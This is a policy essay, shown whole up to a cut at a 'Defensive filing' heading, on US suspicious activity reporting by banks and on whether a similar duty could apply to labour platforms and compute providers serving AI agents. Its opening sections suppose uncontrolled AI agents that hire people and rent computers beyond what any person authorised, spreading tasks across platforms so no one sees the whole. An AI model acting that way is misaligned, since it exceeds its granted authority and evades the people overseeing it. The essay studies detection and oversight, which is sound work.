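# Suspicious activity reporting in finance as a model for flagging AI-directed work

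## What is a suspicious activity report, and how does a bank come to file one?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a financial institution tells the government about a transaction it suspects is linked to crime. American banks have filed SARs since 1996, and casinos, insurers and securities brokers now file them too. AI systems can now post paid tasks on job sites and rent computers by the hour, and some may eventually do so without being told to. A law could require the people and companies who serve these systems to report what looks wrong, as banks already must. This is an idea to test against the banks' experience rather than an established programme.

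An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as browsers, payment accounts and job sites. An AI-directed task is a piece of work that an agent specifies and assigns, whether or not the agent is acting for a person. Most of these tasks are lawful and routine, such as hiring a photographer for a shop owner. A reporting scheme would target uncontrolled AI agents, meaning those that act beyond what any person has authorised. An agent directed by a fraudster is a different problem, since the fraudster controls it. The businesses most likely to encounter an uncontrolled agent are labour platforms and compute providers. Labour platforms are websites such as Upwork, Fiverr or RentAHuman that match people who post tasks with people who do them for pay. Compute providers rent out the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

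### How reporting on suspicion began

The US regime began with cash reporting. Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires disclosure. It makes institutions keep appropriate records and file certain reports about cash and customers, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), the FDIC's manual for bank examiners. Banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep a paper trail, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, published by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system today. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime and banned splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the cash report. According to a FinCEN timeline, the bureau was created in 1990, when financial investigators had too little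 analysis to draw on, and the first general duty to report suspicious activity followed in 1992.

The 1992 Annunzio-Wylie Act let the Treasury require any financial institution to report suspicious transactions. A 1994 law required the Treasury to choose one office to receive the reports. Until then, banks had filled in multiple copies of criminal referral forms under overlapping rules. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) put both laws into practice. It took effect on 1 April 1996 and gave banks one form, one filing point and one database. FinCEN thereby became the country's financial intelligence unit, the government body that receives SARs and makes them available to investigators.

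The draft drew thirty written comments, most of them from banks, credit unions and their trade associations. The commenters generally liked the single form, but a number of them objected to reporting transactions that nobody could firmly link to wrongdoing. FinCEN kept the requirement, arguing that money laundering, unlike many crimes, consists of steps that look lawful, such as opening an account or wiring money. It added that a skilled launderer will spread the steps over several institutions so that none of them sees the whole scheme. Both arguments apply fairly well to AI agents, since hiring a freelancer and renting a server also look lawful, and an agent can spread its tasks over any number of platforms. The commenters had a point, though, because a duty to report whatever looks odd also catches innocent people who have done something odd.

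FinCEN did make a concession on safe deposit boxes. Bank staff had long left customers alone with their boxes, and FinCEN judged that money laundering using only a box was too rare to justify disrupting that practice.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress widened the system again with the USA PATRIOT Act, which extended anti-money-laundering programmes to all financial institutions. Section 314(a) of the act lets government and banks share information, and section 314(b) lets banks share it with one another.

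FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists nine kinds of business that must now file SARs: banks; casinos and card clubs; money services businesses, such as money transmitters; securities brokers and dealers; mutual funds; insurance companies; futures and commodities brokers; loan or finance companies; and the government-sponsored housing enterprises. FinCEN has postponed the requirement for investment advisers until 1 January 2028. Labour platforms and compute providers are not on the list.

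In April 2026 FinCEN proposed an overhaul of the compliance programmes that institutions must run. It was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The proposal does not cover the requirements for SARs themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity pointed out.

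### Identity checks, threshold reports and SARs

*31 CFR Part 1020*, the federal rules for banks, has separate sections for three duties that people often confuse. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, before or while the bank serves them. A bank can complete this check fully without learning anything about what the customer will do next. A bank must file a threshold report when the money involved passes a fixed amount, even if nothing seems suspicious. The main American one is the currency transaction report, required when a person's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a business day. A SAR does require suspicion, but the money need not be cash and the sum may be ordinary.

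Banks also pay for these duties separately. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, found that verifying identity made up an average of 29 percent of compliance costs at 11 selected banks in 2018, and reporting made up 28 percent. The sample was too small to generalise from, but it suggests that a proposal to "do what banks do" for AI agents combines at least two proposals, each with its own costs.

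Suppose a landscaper opens a business account. The bank checks his identity and records that he expects to deposit about $6,000 in cash a month. On Monday 2 March he brings $11,000 in cash to the counter. When the teller mentions that the bank will have to file a form, he takes back $1,800 and deposits $9,200. He deposits $8,700 on Tuesday, $9,500 on Thursday and $9,400 the following Monday, each time at a different branch, for a total of $36,800 in eight days. The KYC check was accurate, but it doesn't help here. He never deposited more than $10,000 in cash in a single day, so the bank has no currency report to file. The bank would therefore have to use a SAR to report these deposits to the government.

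The customer appears to be structuring, the offence of arranging cash transactions to evade the currency report. Under the definition that FinCEN quotes, the transactions can be of any size and spread over several days and institutions. The definition depends on the customer's purpose, so it applies even when the money was legally earned.

### The legal test

The current test for banks is in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction that someone conducts or attempts by, at or through the bank if it involves at least $5,000, alone or added to related transactions, and if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

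- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money.
- The customer has designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act. (This is the landscaper's case.)
- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

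In 1995, some commenters on the draft rule objected to the words "has reason to suspect". FinCEN replied that it wanted to bring a concept of due diligence into reporting. In effect, a bank must file if the facts it has ought to make it suspicious, even if it chose not to look into them. Because failure to file can bring penalties, banks have a motive to read "reason to suspect" broadly.

FinCEN added the $5,000 threshold after receiving comments on the draft rule, to reduce the reporting burden. The threshold for money services businesses is $2,000, according to their rule in the eCFR. Bank regulators also have their own requirements. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners share, lists these alongside FinCEN's. A bank must report a crime by an insider whatever the amount. It must report other criminal violations from $5,000 if it can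 identify a suspect, and from $25,000 if it cannot. It may also voluntarily report smaller or more unusual activity, with the same legal protection.

FinCEN and four banking regulators said explicitly in October 2025 that a bank need not file a report on transactions at or near the $10,000 threshold if nothing else suggests evasion, so the landscaper's four deposits just under that amount are not enough by themselves. Many shopkeepers deposit their takings every day, and $9,000 a day would look much the same on a statement, but what the teller saw sets the landscaper's case apart.

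This test doesn't fit an uncontrolled AI agent well. The duty as a whole covers transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation", but an agent could exceed everything its owner authorised and still post a task that breaks no law. The third item on the list, conduct out of character for the customer, comes closest, but applying it requires someone to know how that customer normally behaves.

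### From alert to filing

Large banks typically use software to screen deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine use. According to the FFIEC manual, some systems apply fixed rules, and others compare an account with its own history or with a group of similar customers. The manual's sample filters for split cash deposits include one for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another for a series of transactions of around $3,000 that total $30,000 over 15 days. It also gives an example of a filter that needs correcting because it flags cash activity only when the day's total exceeds $10,000, and so misses people who deliberately stay under that amount. Employees also refer activity they find suspicious, and a subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review the account, although receiving one does not by itself require a SAR.

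The landscaper's deposits trigger the $7,000-to-$10,000 filter, and on Tuesday 10 March an alert reaches an analyst. The bank does not suspect anything yet, because an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert when the account doesn't usually receive that much money. The analyst pulls the account history and the notes from when the landscaper became a customer, and may search public sources. She finds deposits of $36,800 against an expected $6,000 a month, the use of four branches, and a note from the first teller. She can also have someone call the landscaper to ask where the cash came from. Receipts from the sale of two trucks would explain the amount, but not why he took $1,800 back.

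The bank's analyst does not have to prove a crime, or even name one with confidence. She describes what the bank has seen as well as she can, and law enforcement investigates. This matters for any attempt to extend the model, because the person reporting needs to recognise something unusual but doesn't have to explain it. The analyst can recognise it because she has months of account history, a record of what the customer said he would do, and a colleague who met him.

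Her findings go to the officer or committee with authority to decide whether to file. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process. Examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file was significant or came with evidence of bad faith. The manual also advises banks to document decisions not to file, but that advice is out of date. FinCEN and the regulators stated in their October 2025 answers that banks are neither required nor expected to do this, and that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to keep a record.

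If the bank decides to file, it fills in an electronic form with fields for the subject and the type of activity. Some fields can't be left blank, though the bank may tick "unknown". The narrative is the most important part, because it is the only place on the form where the bank summarises what happened and why it seemed suspicious. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of transactions of up to one megabyte, but it must still write out the account and can't just put "see attachment". The narrative on the landscaper would cover who he is, what he had told the bank to expect, the four deposits with their dates and branches, the conversation at the counter, and his answer when the bank asked about the money. An investigator may read this with no other knowledge of him, so an unclear narrative can make the whole report useless.

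A bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of its "initial detection" of facts that may be a basis for filing. A bank that has no suspect may take another 30 days to identify one, up to a limit of 60 days. FFIEC explains that the period begins only when the bank has conducted an appropriate review and determined that the transaction is suspicious within the meaning of the rule, so an alert alone does not start it. FFIEC asks only that the bank complete the review in a reasonable time. If the landscaper's bank determines on 24 March that the deposits are suspicious, the SAR is due by 23 April, 52 days after the first deposit. A strict examiner might start counting on 2 March, since the teller had seen enough by then. For urgent matters, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

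After filing, the bank keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. It must give the supporting documents to FinCEN or law enforcement on request, without a subpoena. If the deposits continue, the bank may file again. In 2000 FinCEN suggested filing a new report at least every 90 days for continuing activity, and over time banks came to treat this as a requirement to re-examine every customer they had reported. FinCEN has now told banks that they don't have to do this. A bank that prefers the old cycle files its follow-up report 150 days after it first detected the activity.

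### Secrecy and protection from lawsuits

The landscaper must not learn of the SAR. The U.S. Code bars the bank, and anyone who works or has worked for it, from telling a person involved in the transaction about the report or revealing anything that would give it away. Government employees who know of the report face a similar ban, with an exception for their official duties. If a private litigant subpoenas the SAR, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN of the request. The bank also may not reveal that no SAR exists, because if it could deny some reports, its silence would confirm the others.

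The ban covers the report but not the underlying facts. Banks had been unsure what they could say when a customer asked why a payment had stopped, and in September 2026 the agencies tried to settle the matter in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A bank may ask about the source of funds, tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, and discuss the dates and amounts involved. It may do so even if a sensible person could work out from the conversation that a SAR probably exists. So the landscaper's bank can tell him that his deposits look suspicious but not that it has reported them, which is a hard distinction for a branch employee to maintain in conversation.

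FinCEN and the regulators justified the secrecy by saying that a disclosure could alert suspects, discourage institutions from filing, and endanger the people who file.

In return for the duty to report, the bank gets a safe harbour. Neither the bank nor its staff can be liable to any person, under federal or state law or under a contract, for making a report, whether required or voluntary, or for not telling the customer about it. The safe harbour does not apply against the government, because the U.S. Code expressly preserves the government's power to bring civil or criminal actions to enforce its own laws. A bank therefore has little to fear from an innocent landscaper it reports, but it may have to answer to its regulator if it fails to report a guilty one.

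### What happens to the report

A filed SAR goes into FinCEN's database but does not open an investigation. The database received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). By statute, FinCEN must refer reports to the appropriate agencies, and it seems to do this largely by letting them search the database. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 464 federal, state and local agencies in law enforcement, regulation and national security have access to its search tool, and their staff ran over 2.52 million searches that year. Some federal agencies have built the data into their own systems and ran another 61.38 million searches there. A number that large must include a lot of automated matching, so it is a poor measure of how many SARs people have read.

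A police department without direct access can ask a state coordinator, such as the state police or the attorney general's office, to search on its behalf. GAO estimated that relatively few local agencies did so in 2018, and found that some may not have known the reports existed. The landscaper's SAR might sit in the database for years until a tax investigator searches for his name while working on something else.

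Investigators can also ask banks for information under section 314(a). An agency that suspects someone of money laundering or terrorist financing sends FinCEN the person's name and certifies that the investigation rests on credible evidence. According to its fact sheet on the programme (FinCEN, 2025), FinCEN notifies contacts at institutions across the country every two weeks that new names are waiting on a secure portal. Each institution searches for accounts the person has held in the past 12 months and for transactions made outside an account in the past six months. It has two weeks to report a match, and does not reply if it finds none. A match is only a lead, and investigators still need a subpoena or other legal process to get the actual documents.

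In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 of these requests, 58 of them related to terrorism and the rest to money laundering. They came from 114 agencies and named 6,883 subjects. The programme reached 13,887 institutions, which returned 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each subject. Each search begins with little more than a name and address, and it depends on the KYC checks because a bank can match a name only if it knows whose accounts it holds. If the landscaper's deposits were drug money, a single 314(a) request could find accounts at other banks that his own bank did not know about.

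Section 314(b) addresses the weakness FinCEN described in 1996, that a launderer can divide his business among banks so that no single bank knows about all of it. Institutions that register may share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorist activity. Participation is voluntary. According to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*, institutions have a safe harbour from liability when they share, and the information may concern fraud. FinCEN replaced its guidance on 12 June 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026), the new guidance clarifies, among other things, that institutions may share in real time. If the landscaper has an account at a second bank and both banks have registered, the first can ask the second whether it has also been receiving $9,000 cash deposits. The two can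 then file a joint SAR.

Banks appear to use this channel much less than they could. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered institutions in fiscal 2025, roughly half the number that section 314(a) requests reach. About 1,690 institutions mentioned 314(b) in the narratives of some 65,480 SARs, around 1.4 percent of the year's total. The share of SARs that drew on shared information is probably higher, because a bank might not mention the sharing. Still, most SARs seem to record what one institution could see by itself, even though banks can get legal protection for sharing information.

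### Asking first: the British variant

Under the United Kingdom's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is dealing with criminal property may commit an offence if it goes ahead with a transaction. It can protect itself by first seeking consent from the National Crime Agency, which houses the British financial intelligence unit. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may proceed. A refusal blocks the transaction for a further 31 days, which a court can extend, while investigators consider whether to restrain the money.

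American banks have no equivalent. They report during or after a transaction and decide for themselves whether to carry it out and keep the customer. Law enforcement can ask in writing for a suspect's account to be left open, but the FFIEC notes that the bank still decides. If the landscaper asked a New York bank to wire his $36,800 abroad, the bank would have to decide for itself whether to send the money, while a London bank could hold the transfer while it waited for an answer from the authorities.

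## How many reports are filed, and how many lead to anything?

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN gives these totals for the past four fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | SARs | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
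| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Filings grew faster before that. Institutions filed 2.75 million SARs in calendar 2019, according to FinCEN's notice on SAR paperwork, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). The annual number has risen by about three quarters in six years.

Some publications give a lower total for 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million, 8 percent more than in 2024. That count is for the calendar year, but a three-month shift can't explain a gap of 700,000. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, explains that the 4.1 million covers only original filings. When a bank reports again on the same activity, it files under the original report's number, so the follow-up doesn't appear as a new SAR. These continuing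 reports make up roughly 15 percent of filings, and corrected or amended reports add about 5 percent. Including both brings the total to around 4.9 million, close to FinCEN's figure. Butler's claim that FinCEN has only ever published counts of originals is too strong, because FinCEN's figure of 2.75 million for 2019 includes continuing reports.

Many SARs describe something odd about the money and name no particular crime. Among banks, savings associations and credit unions, the most common category in 2025 was suspicion about the source of funds (9.08 percent), followed by transactions with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose (9.04 percent) and transactions below the currency-report threshold (8.65 percent), where the landscaper's deposits belong. In 2019, 44 percent of SAR narratives filled half a page or less, and another 39 percent filled no more than a page. FinCEN also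 sampled SARs from two of the largest filers that don't take deposits, and found that 94 percent of their longer narratives were long because they listed transactions the filer seemed to have tracked automatically. Only 6 percent seemed to have needed more analysis.

A small number of institutions file most of these reports. Of the 12,148 that filed in 2019, ten (six banks and four money services businesses) sent nearly half of the total, and just under 2 percent sent 81 percent. More than half filed fewer than ten SARs. Butler puts the average community bank at less than one SAR a week and the largest institutions at more than 500 a day. The national total is therefore a poor guide to how much crime there is. If the ten largest filers had adjusted their software in 2019 and each filed 20 percent more, the total would have risen by about a quarter of a million. Butler expects AI agents that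 write up cases for banks to cause a surge of this kind over the next two to four years.

### Starting a case and supporting one

Yield is the share of reports that lead to a specified result, and it depends heavily on the result chosen. If a tax investigator finds the SAR on the landscaper while reading new filings and opens a case, the SAR has started an investigation. If she is already investigating him and finds the SAR by searching for his name, it has supported an investigation already under way.

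The most useful American figures on both questions come from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax agency's criminal branch. Its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports that 11.7 percent of the investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a BSA filing. Of those investigations, 89.3 percent began with a SAR, 9.2 percent with a currency report, and 1.5 percent with an ordinary business's report of a large cash payment. SARs therefore started about 10.4 percent of all the investigations opened. IRS-CI opened 2,792 in total, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), so about 327 began with a BSA filing, including about 292 that began with a SAR.

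The supporting figure is much higher. In 79.7 percent of the investigations opened, or about 2,225, the primary subject had at least one SAR on file, and in 66.8 percent the subject had at least one currency report. But these percentages show only that a report existed. The investigation might have caused the SAR, since a subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review the account. IRS-CI also doesn't say how common such reports are among similar people and businesses that it never investigates. A restaurant that takes a lot of cash will probably have currency reports on file whether or not the owner pays his taxes.

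IRS-CI also claims a 98 percent conviction rate for fiscal 2023 to 2025 in cases where the primary subject had a filing, compared with an overall rate of 89 percent in fiscal 2025. The difference is probably due to how the agency calculated the two rates, not to the reports. Subjects with filings accounted for 88.6 percent of the investigations that the agency recommended for prosecution. If both rates measured the same thing over the same period, only about a fifth of the remaining cases could have ended in conviction, which is implausibly low.

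The tax agency's count of cases started by SARs, on the other hand, is probably too low. IRS-CI leads or takes part in SAR review teams in 94 federal judicial districts, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026). The teams meet regularly, pick out the reports worth pursuing and assign each lead to a federal agency. The 292 cases don't include any that the FBI opens after one of these meetings.

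FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI cases began with a report. It says that in fiscal 2025 the bureau arrested 5,957 subjects "tied to" SARs or currency reports and indicted 4,727, and that 2,795 such subjects were convicted. The share of active investigations linked to these reports ranges from 15.1 percent in international terrorism to 47.6 percent in organised drug crime. Across the five programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 SARs named an FBI subject, or 0.4 percent of the year's filings. The rest may still be useful, because a SAR that matches nobody this year may match someone later.

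Counting reports one by one also understates how useful they can be together. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. These are showcase examples, so the typical case surely involves fewer.

Most of the evidence in favour of SARs concerns people investigators already knew about. An uncontrolled AI agent would often have no police file and no name to search for, so a report about it would usually have to start the case, which SARs seldom do.

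### "28.7 million reports, 275 investigations"

Critics of the system reduce these figures to a single, much bleaker ratio. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the number of Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025 with the number of criminal investigations that Anthony calculates they started.

The ratio has several faults. Currency reports, which require no suspicion, make up three quarters of the 28.7 million. The 275 covers IRS-CI alone, although hundreds of agencies can search the database. Anthony didn't have the number of investigations for 2025, so he averaged earlier years and got 2,631, below the actual 2,792. He also writes that SARs started 11.7 percent of investigations, but that is the share for all Bank Secrecy Act filings. His 275 matches 89.3 percent of 11.7 percent of his estimate. If he calculated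 it that way, he counted only the investigations that SARs started and compared them with reports of every kind.

With the actual number of investigations, and with each kind of report compared to the cases it started, the sums for IRS-CI come out like this:

| Calculation | Investigations started | Reports filed | Reports per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony's | 275 | 28.7 million | 104,000 |
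| All Bank Secrecy Act reports | 327 | 28.7 million | 88,000 |
| SARs only | 292 | 4.8 million | 16,400 |
| Currency reports only | 30 | 21.5 million | 715,000 |

The ratio for SARs is about six times Anthony's, but still very low. If SARs started ten times as many investigations across the whole government as they did at IRS-CI, there would be one new investigation for about every 1,600 SARs. Anthony also calculates a generous success rate of 0.02 percent by assuming that reports prompted all 5,957 of the FBI's arrests. Under the same assumption, the rate with only SARs in the denominator would be 0.12 percent, or one arrest for every 800 SARs.

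Anthony has a better argument, about when the reports help. The case for making banks report their customers is that crime would otherwise go unnoticed. If the reports mostly help after the police have noticed a crime, he argues, investigators could get the same information with a warrant, and the government wouldn't need to collect reports on millions of people in advance. He repeats a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who asked what the FBI used the data for and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

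A warrant would not replace everything a SAR does. An investigator has to know which bank to send the warrant to, and she may learn of the landscaper's account at a second bank only because that bank filed a SAR. She could look for other accounts with a section 314(a) request, but only in a laundering or terrorism case. She also needs probable cause, which she may not have until she has seen some of the financial evidence. Anthony's argument is strongest where investigators already know the bank and have grounds for a warrant. In those cases a SAR mostly saves time, which is a weaker reason to keep files on people nobody has accused of anything.

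### What investigators report, and what nobody records

For its 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 agents, analysts and prosecutors at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These users most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an ongoing investigation. This is some evidence against the warrant argument, since a warrant for a known suspect's account may not lead to people the investigator hasn't heard of. GAO also found that agencies searched FinCEN's database in connection with about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

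FinCEN runs its own survey, with even better results. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded in fiscal 2025. Of these, 92 percent said the data had supported existing investigations or examinations, 90 percent said it had helped to identify new leads, and 86 percent said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns in a footnote that response rates were below 80 percent and that it did not analyse whether non-respondents differed from respondents. The actual rates may have been much lower, since GAO found in 2024 that response rates for FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 ranged from 2 to 10 percent. People who find a database useful are presumably more willing to answer questions about it.

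The 86 percent in this survey is compatible with the 11.7 percent at IRS-CI because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of investigations, though Anthony sees a direct conflict between them. An agent who opened one case from a SAR and nineteen from other sources could truthfully tell FinCEN that she had used the data to open a new investigation.

Following reports through to arrests and convictions would give better evidence, but the agencies mostly don't do this. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that they largely do not collect data on their use of the reports or the effect on cases, so FinCEN can't give banks a comprehensive account of which filings helped. Congress had tried to fix this with a 2021 law that requires the Justice Department to publish annual statistics, including how often reports contribute to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies that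 Justice contacted for its first annual report supplied those statistics. Its second report, for fiscal 2022, included more data, and GAO has closed its two recommendations as implemented, although Justice satisfied one of them by surveying its own agencies about their ability to record such data.

GAO found in 2024 that no comprehensive, government-wide data existed on the outcomes of investigations into illicit finance, though there are partial counts. Among defendants facing charges under money-laundering-related statutes in fiscal 2022, 971 had a guilty outcome and 647 had the charges dismissed. Institutions filed 4.3 million SARs that year, but the share that led to a guilty outcome can't be calculated from these figures, because SARs also contribute to fraud, tax and drug cases in which nobody brings a laundering charge. In all seven of GAO's group interviews with financial institutions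 and their associations, representatives asked for more feedback from law enforcement, and they said that knowing whether their SARs had helped would improve their compliance programmes.

### Currency reports that nobody opens

For currency reports, at least, there is data on how many are accessed. Institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of these through FinCEN's portal over the same period. That figure excludes searches in agencies' own systems, so GAO also counted access in either place, but only for 2023. Agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year.

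This is consistent with IRS-CI's finding that two thirds of its investigations involve a subject with a currency report. Most people who deposit a lot of cash are never investigated, so nearly all the reports can go unread even if investigators check for them in every case.

The $10,000 threshold for currency reports dates from 1972, and the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the 2023 equivalent was about $72,880, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. It recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. IRS-CI points out that 46 percent of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a primary subject with a currency report below $20,000. A threshold of $20,000 or more would have eliminated those reports, but nobody knows how many of the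 investigations depended on them.

FinCEN's analysis for GAO's 2020 study found that doubling the dollar thresholds for both kinds of report would have cut banks' 2018 currency reports by 65 percent but their SARs by only 21 percent. The designers of a scheme that relies on suspicion therefore can't easily control the number of reports by changing one threshold.

### What the reports cost

In 2020 FinCEN estimated that institutions spent about $206 million and 5.4 million hours a year investigating, evaluating and filing SARs, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). Based on the 2.75 million SARs filed in 2019, that is about two hours and $75 per report.

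Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) describes part of the method. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had calculated that banks file a SAR in 42 percent of the cases they open from alerts. FinCEN used that rate to estimate that institutions had evaluated about 5.56 million cases to produce the original SARs of 2019, and it allowed about 20 minutes for each case. That seems short for a review like the one the landscaper's deposits needed. FinCEN acknowledged that it had left out some steps because it lacked the data to estimate their cost.

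Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* reports that FinCEN estimated an average of 1.98 hours per SAR, while a later Bank Policy Institute survey put it at 21.41. In a joint letter that SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* summarises, trade associations argued that an estimate must include every step involved because all are integral to filing. The associations want a lighter burden, so they have a reason to prefer the higher number. The survey average also comes from banks. Money services businesses, which filed a third of SARs in 2019, may work faster. The true average is probably between the two estimates.

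GAO found that the direct costs of all Bank Secrecy Act duties, including identity checks and training, ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million in 2018 at the 11 banks it studied. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Anthony's figure of $59 billion a year comes from a LexisNexis study of all financial-crime compliance costs, so it also covers more than SARs.

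### Britain and some older estimates

The British system is smaller, and its volume has stopped growing. The UK's financial intelligence unit received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, 0.6 percent fewer than the year before, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The peak was about 901,000 in 2021–22. Filing is also concentrated in the UK. The National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report* shows that banks sent 725,382 of the latest year's reports, or 83.7 percent of the total, through the new online portal alone.

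Britain's system of consent requests lets it measure one kind of yield that the United States cannot. Each request requires a decision by a deadline, which makes the result much easier to record. The unit received 57,666 of these requests in the year. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, they led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as freezing an account, or one measure for about every 28 requests. The sum denied to suspects was a record £382.6 million. Requests make up only about 7 percent of British SARs and concern money that the authorities can still stop, so their yield is not a good guide to the yield of the rest.

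A 2017 study by Europol, the European Union's police agency, is still often cited in arguments about how many reports lead to anything. It covered the reports that financial intelligence units in the member states received from 2006 to 2014. The study found that authorities investigated only about 10 percent of them further, and that this share had hardly changed since 2006. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands received more than 65 percent of the reports, so the European average is a poor guide to most of the other countries.

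A 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey covered 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs brought any follow-up from law enforcement. This figure probably understates use, because it leaves out cases where an investigator read a SAR and needed nothing more from the bank. It can't be compared directly with Europol's 10 percent, which concerns further investigation, or with IRS-CI's one in 16,400, which concerns new cases at a single agency.

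### Deterrence

Even a perfect record of what happened to every SAR would leave out the crimes that reporting prevented. If a drug dealer keeps his cash in a storage unit because he's afraid a bank would report him, there is no SAR, investigation or conviction, so the statistics don't show that reporting deterred him.

The case of TD Bank suggests that launderers seek out banks with weak monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024 the bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring. At least three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and employees called the bank a "convenient" target for criminals. If launderers do choose banks this way, stronger monitoring presumably deters some of them, but a network that moves to a bank with weaker monitoring still launders its money. To find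 out how much laundering the system prevents and how much it only moves to other banks, researchers would need to compare banks that must file SARs with similar banks that don't have to. No such comparison group exists, because the duty took effect for all American banks on the same day in 1996.

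## Why do banks report so much?

A bank can face a very large fine for missing a SAR it should have filed, but filing a useless one loses it little more than the cost of filing. The safe harbour protects it from liability to the customer, and regulators don't fine banks for reporting too much. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler, "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." He added that nobody ever has and that he doubts anyone ever will.

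### What missed reports can cost

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act violations and conspiracy to launder money. It agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion criminal penalty and a $452.4 million forfeiture, and to pay FinCEN a $1.3 billion civil penalty (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). According to the US Treasury (2024), the civil penalty was the largest against a bank in the department's history. TD also accepted an outside monitor for four years and must file the SARs it missed.

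FinCEN found that TD had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. FinCEN estimates that a SAR costs about $75, so its penalty against TD would pay for some 17 million SARs, more than the whole country files in three years. If a SAR takes ten times as long as FinCEN thinks, as the banks' own survey suggests, the penalty would still pay for about 1.7 million. A compliance officer who is unsure about a case can easily see that an unnecessary report is a cheaper mistake than a missed one.

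But TD had done much worse than misjudge a customer. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the bank added no new detection patterns to its monitoring software from at least 2014 to late 2022. It told branches to stop sending internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and it let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close. FinCEN had also penalised it in 2013 for failing to report transactions in Scott Rothstein's Ponzi scheme. A bank that runs a decent programme and misses one launderer has done much less wrong, but its officers can't be sure that a regulator will later agree.

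### Defensive filing

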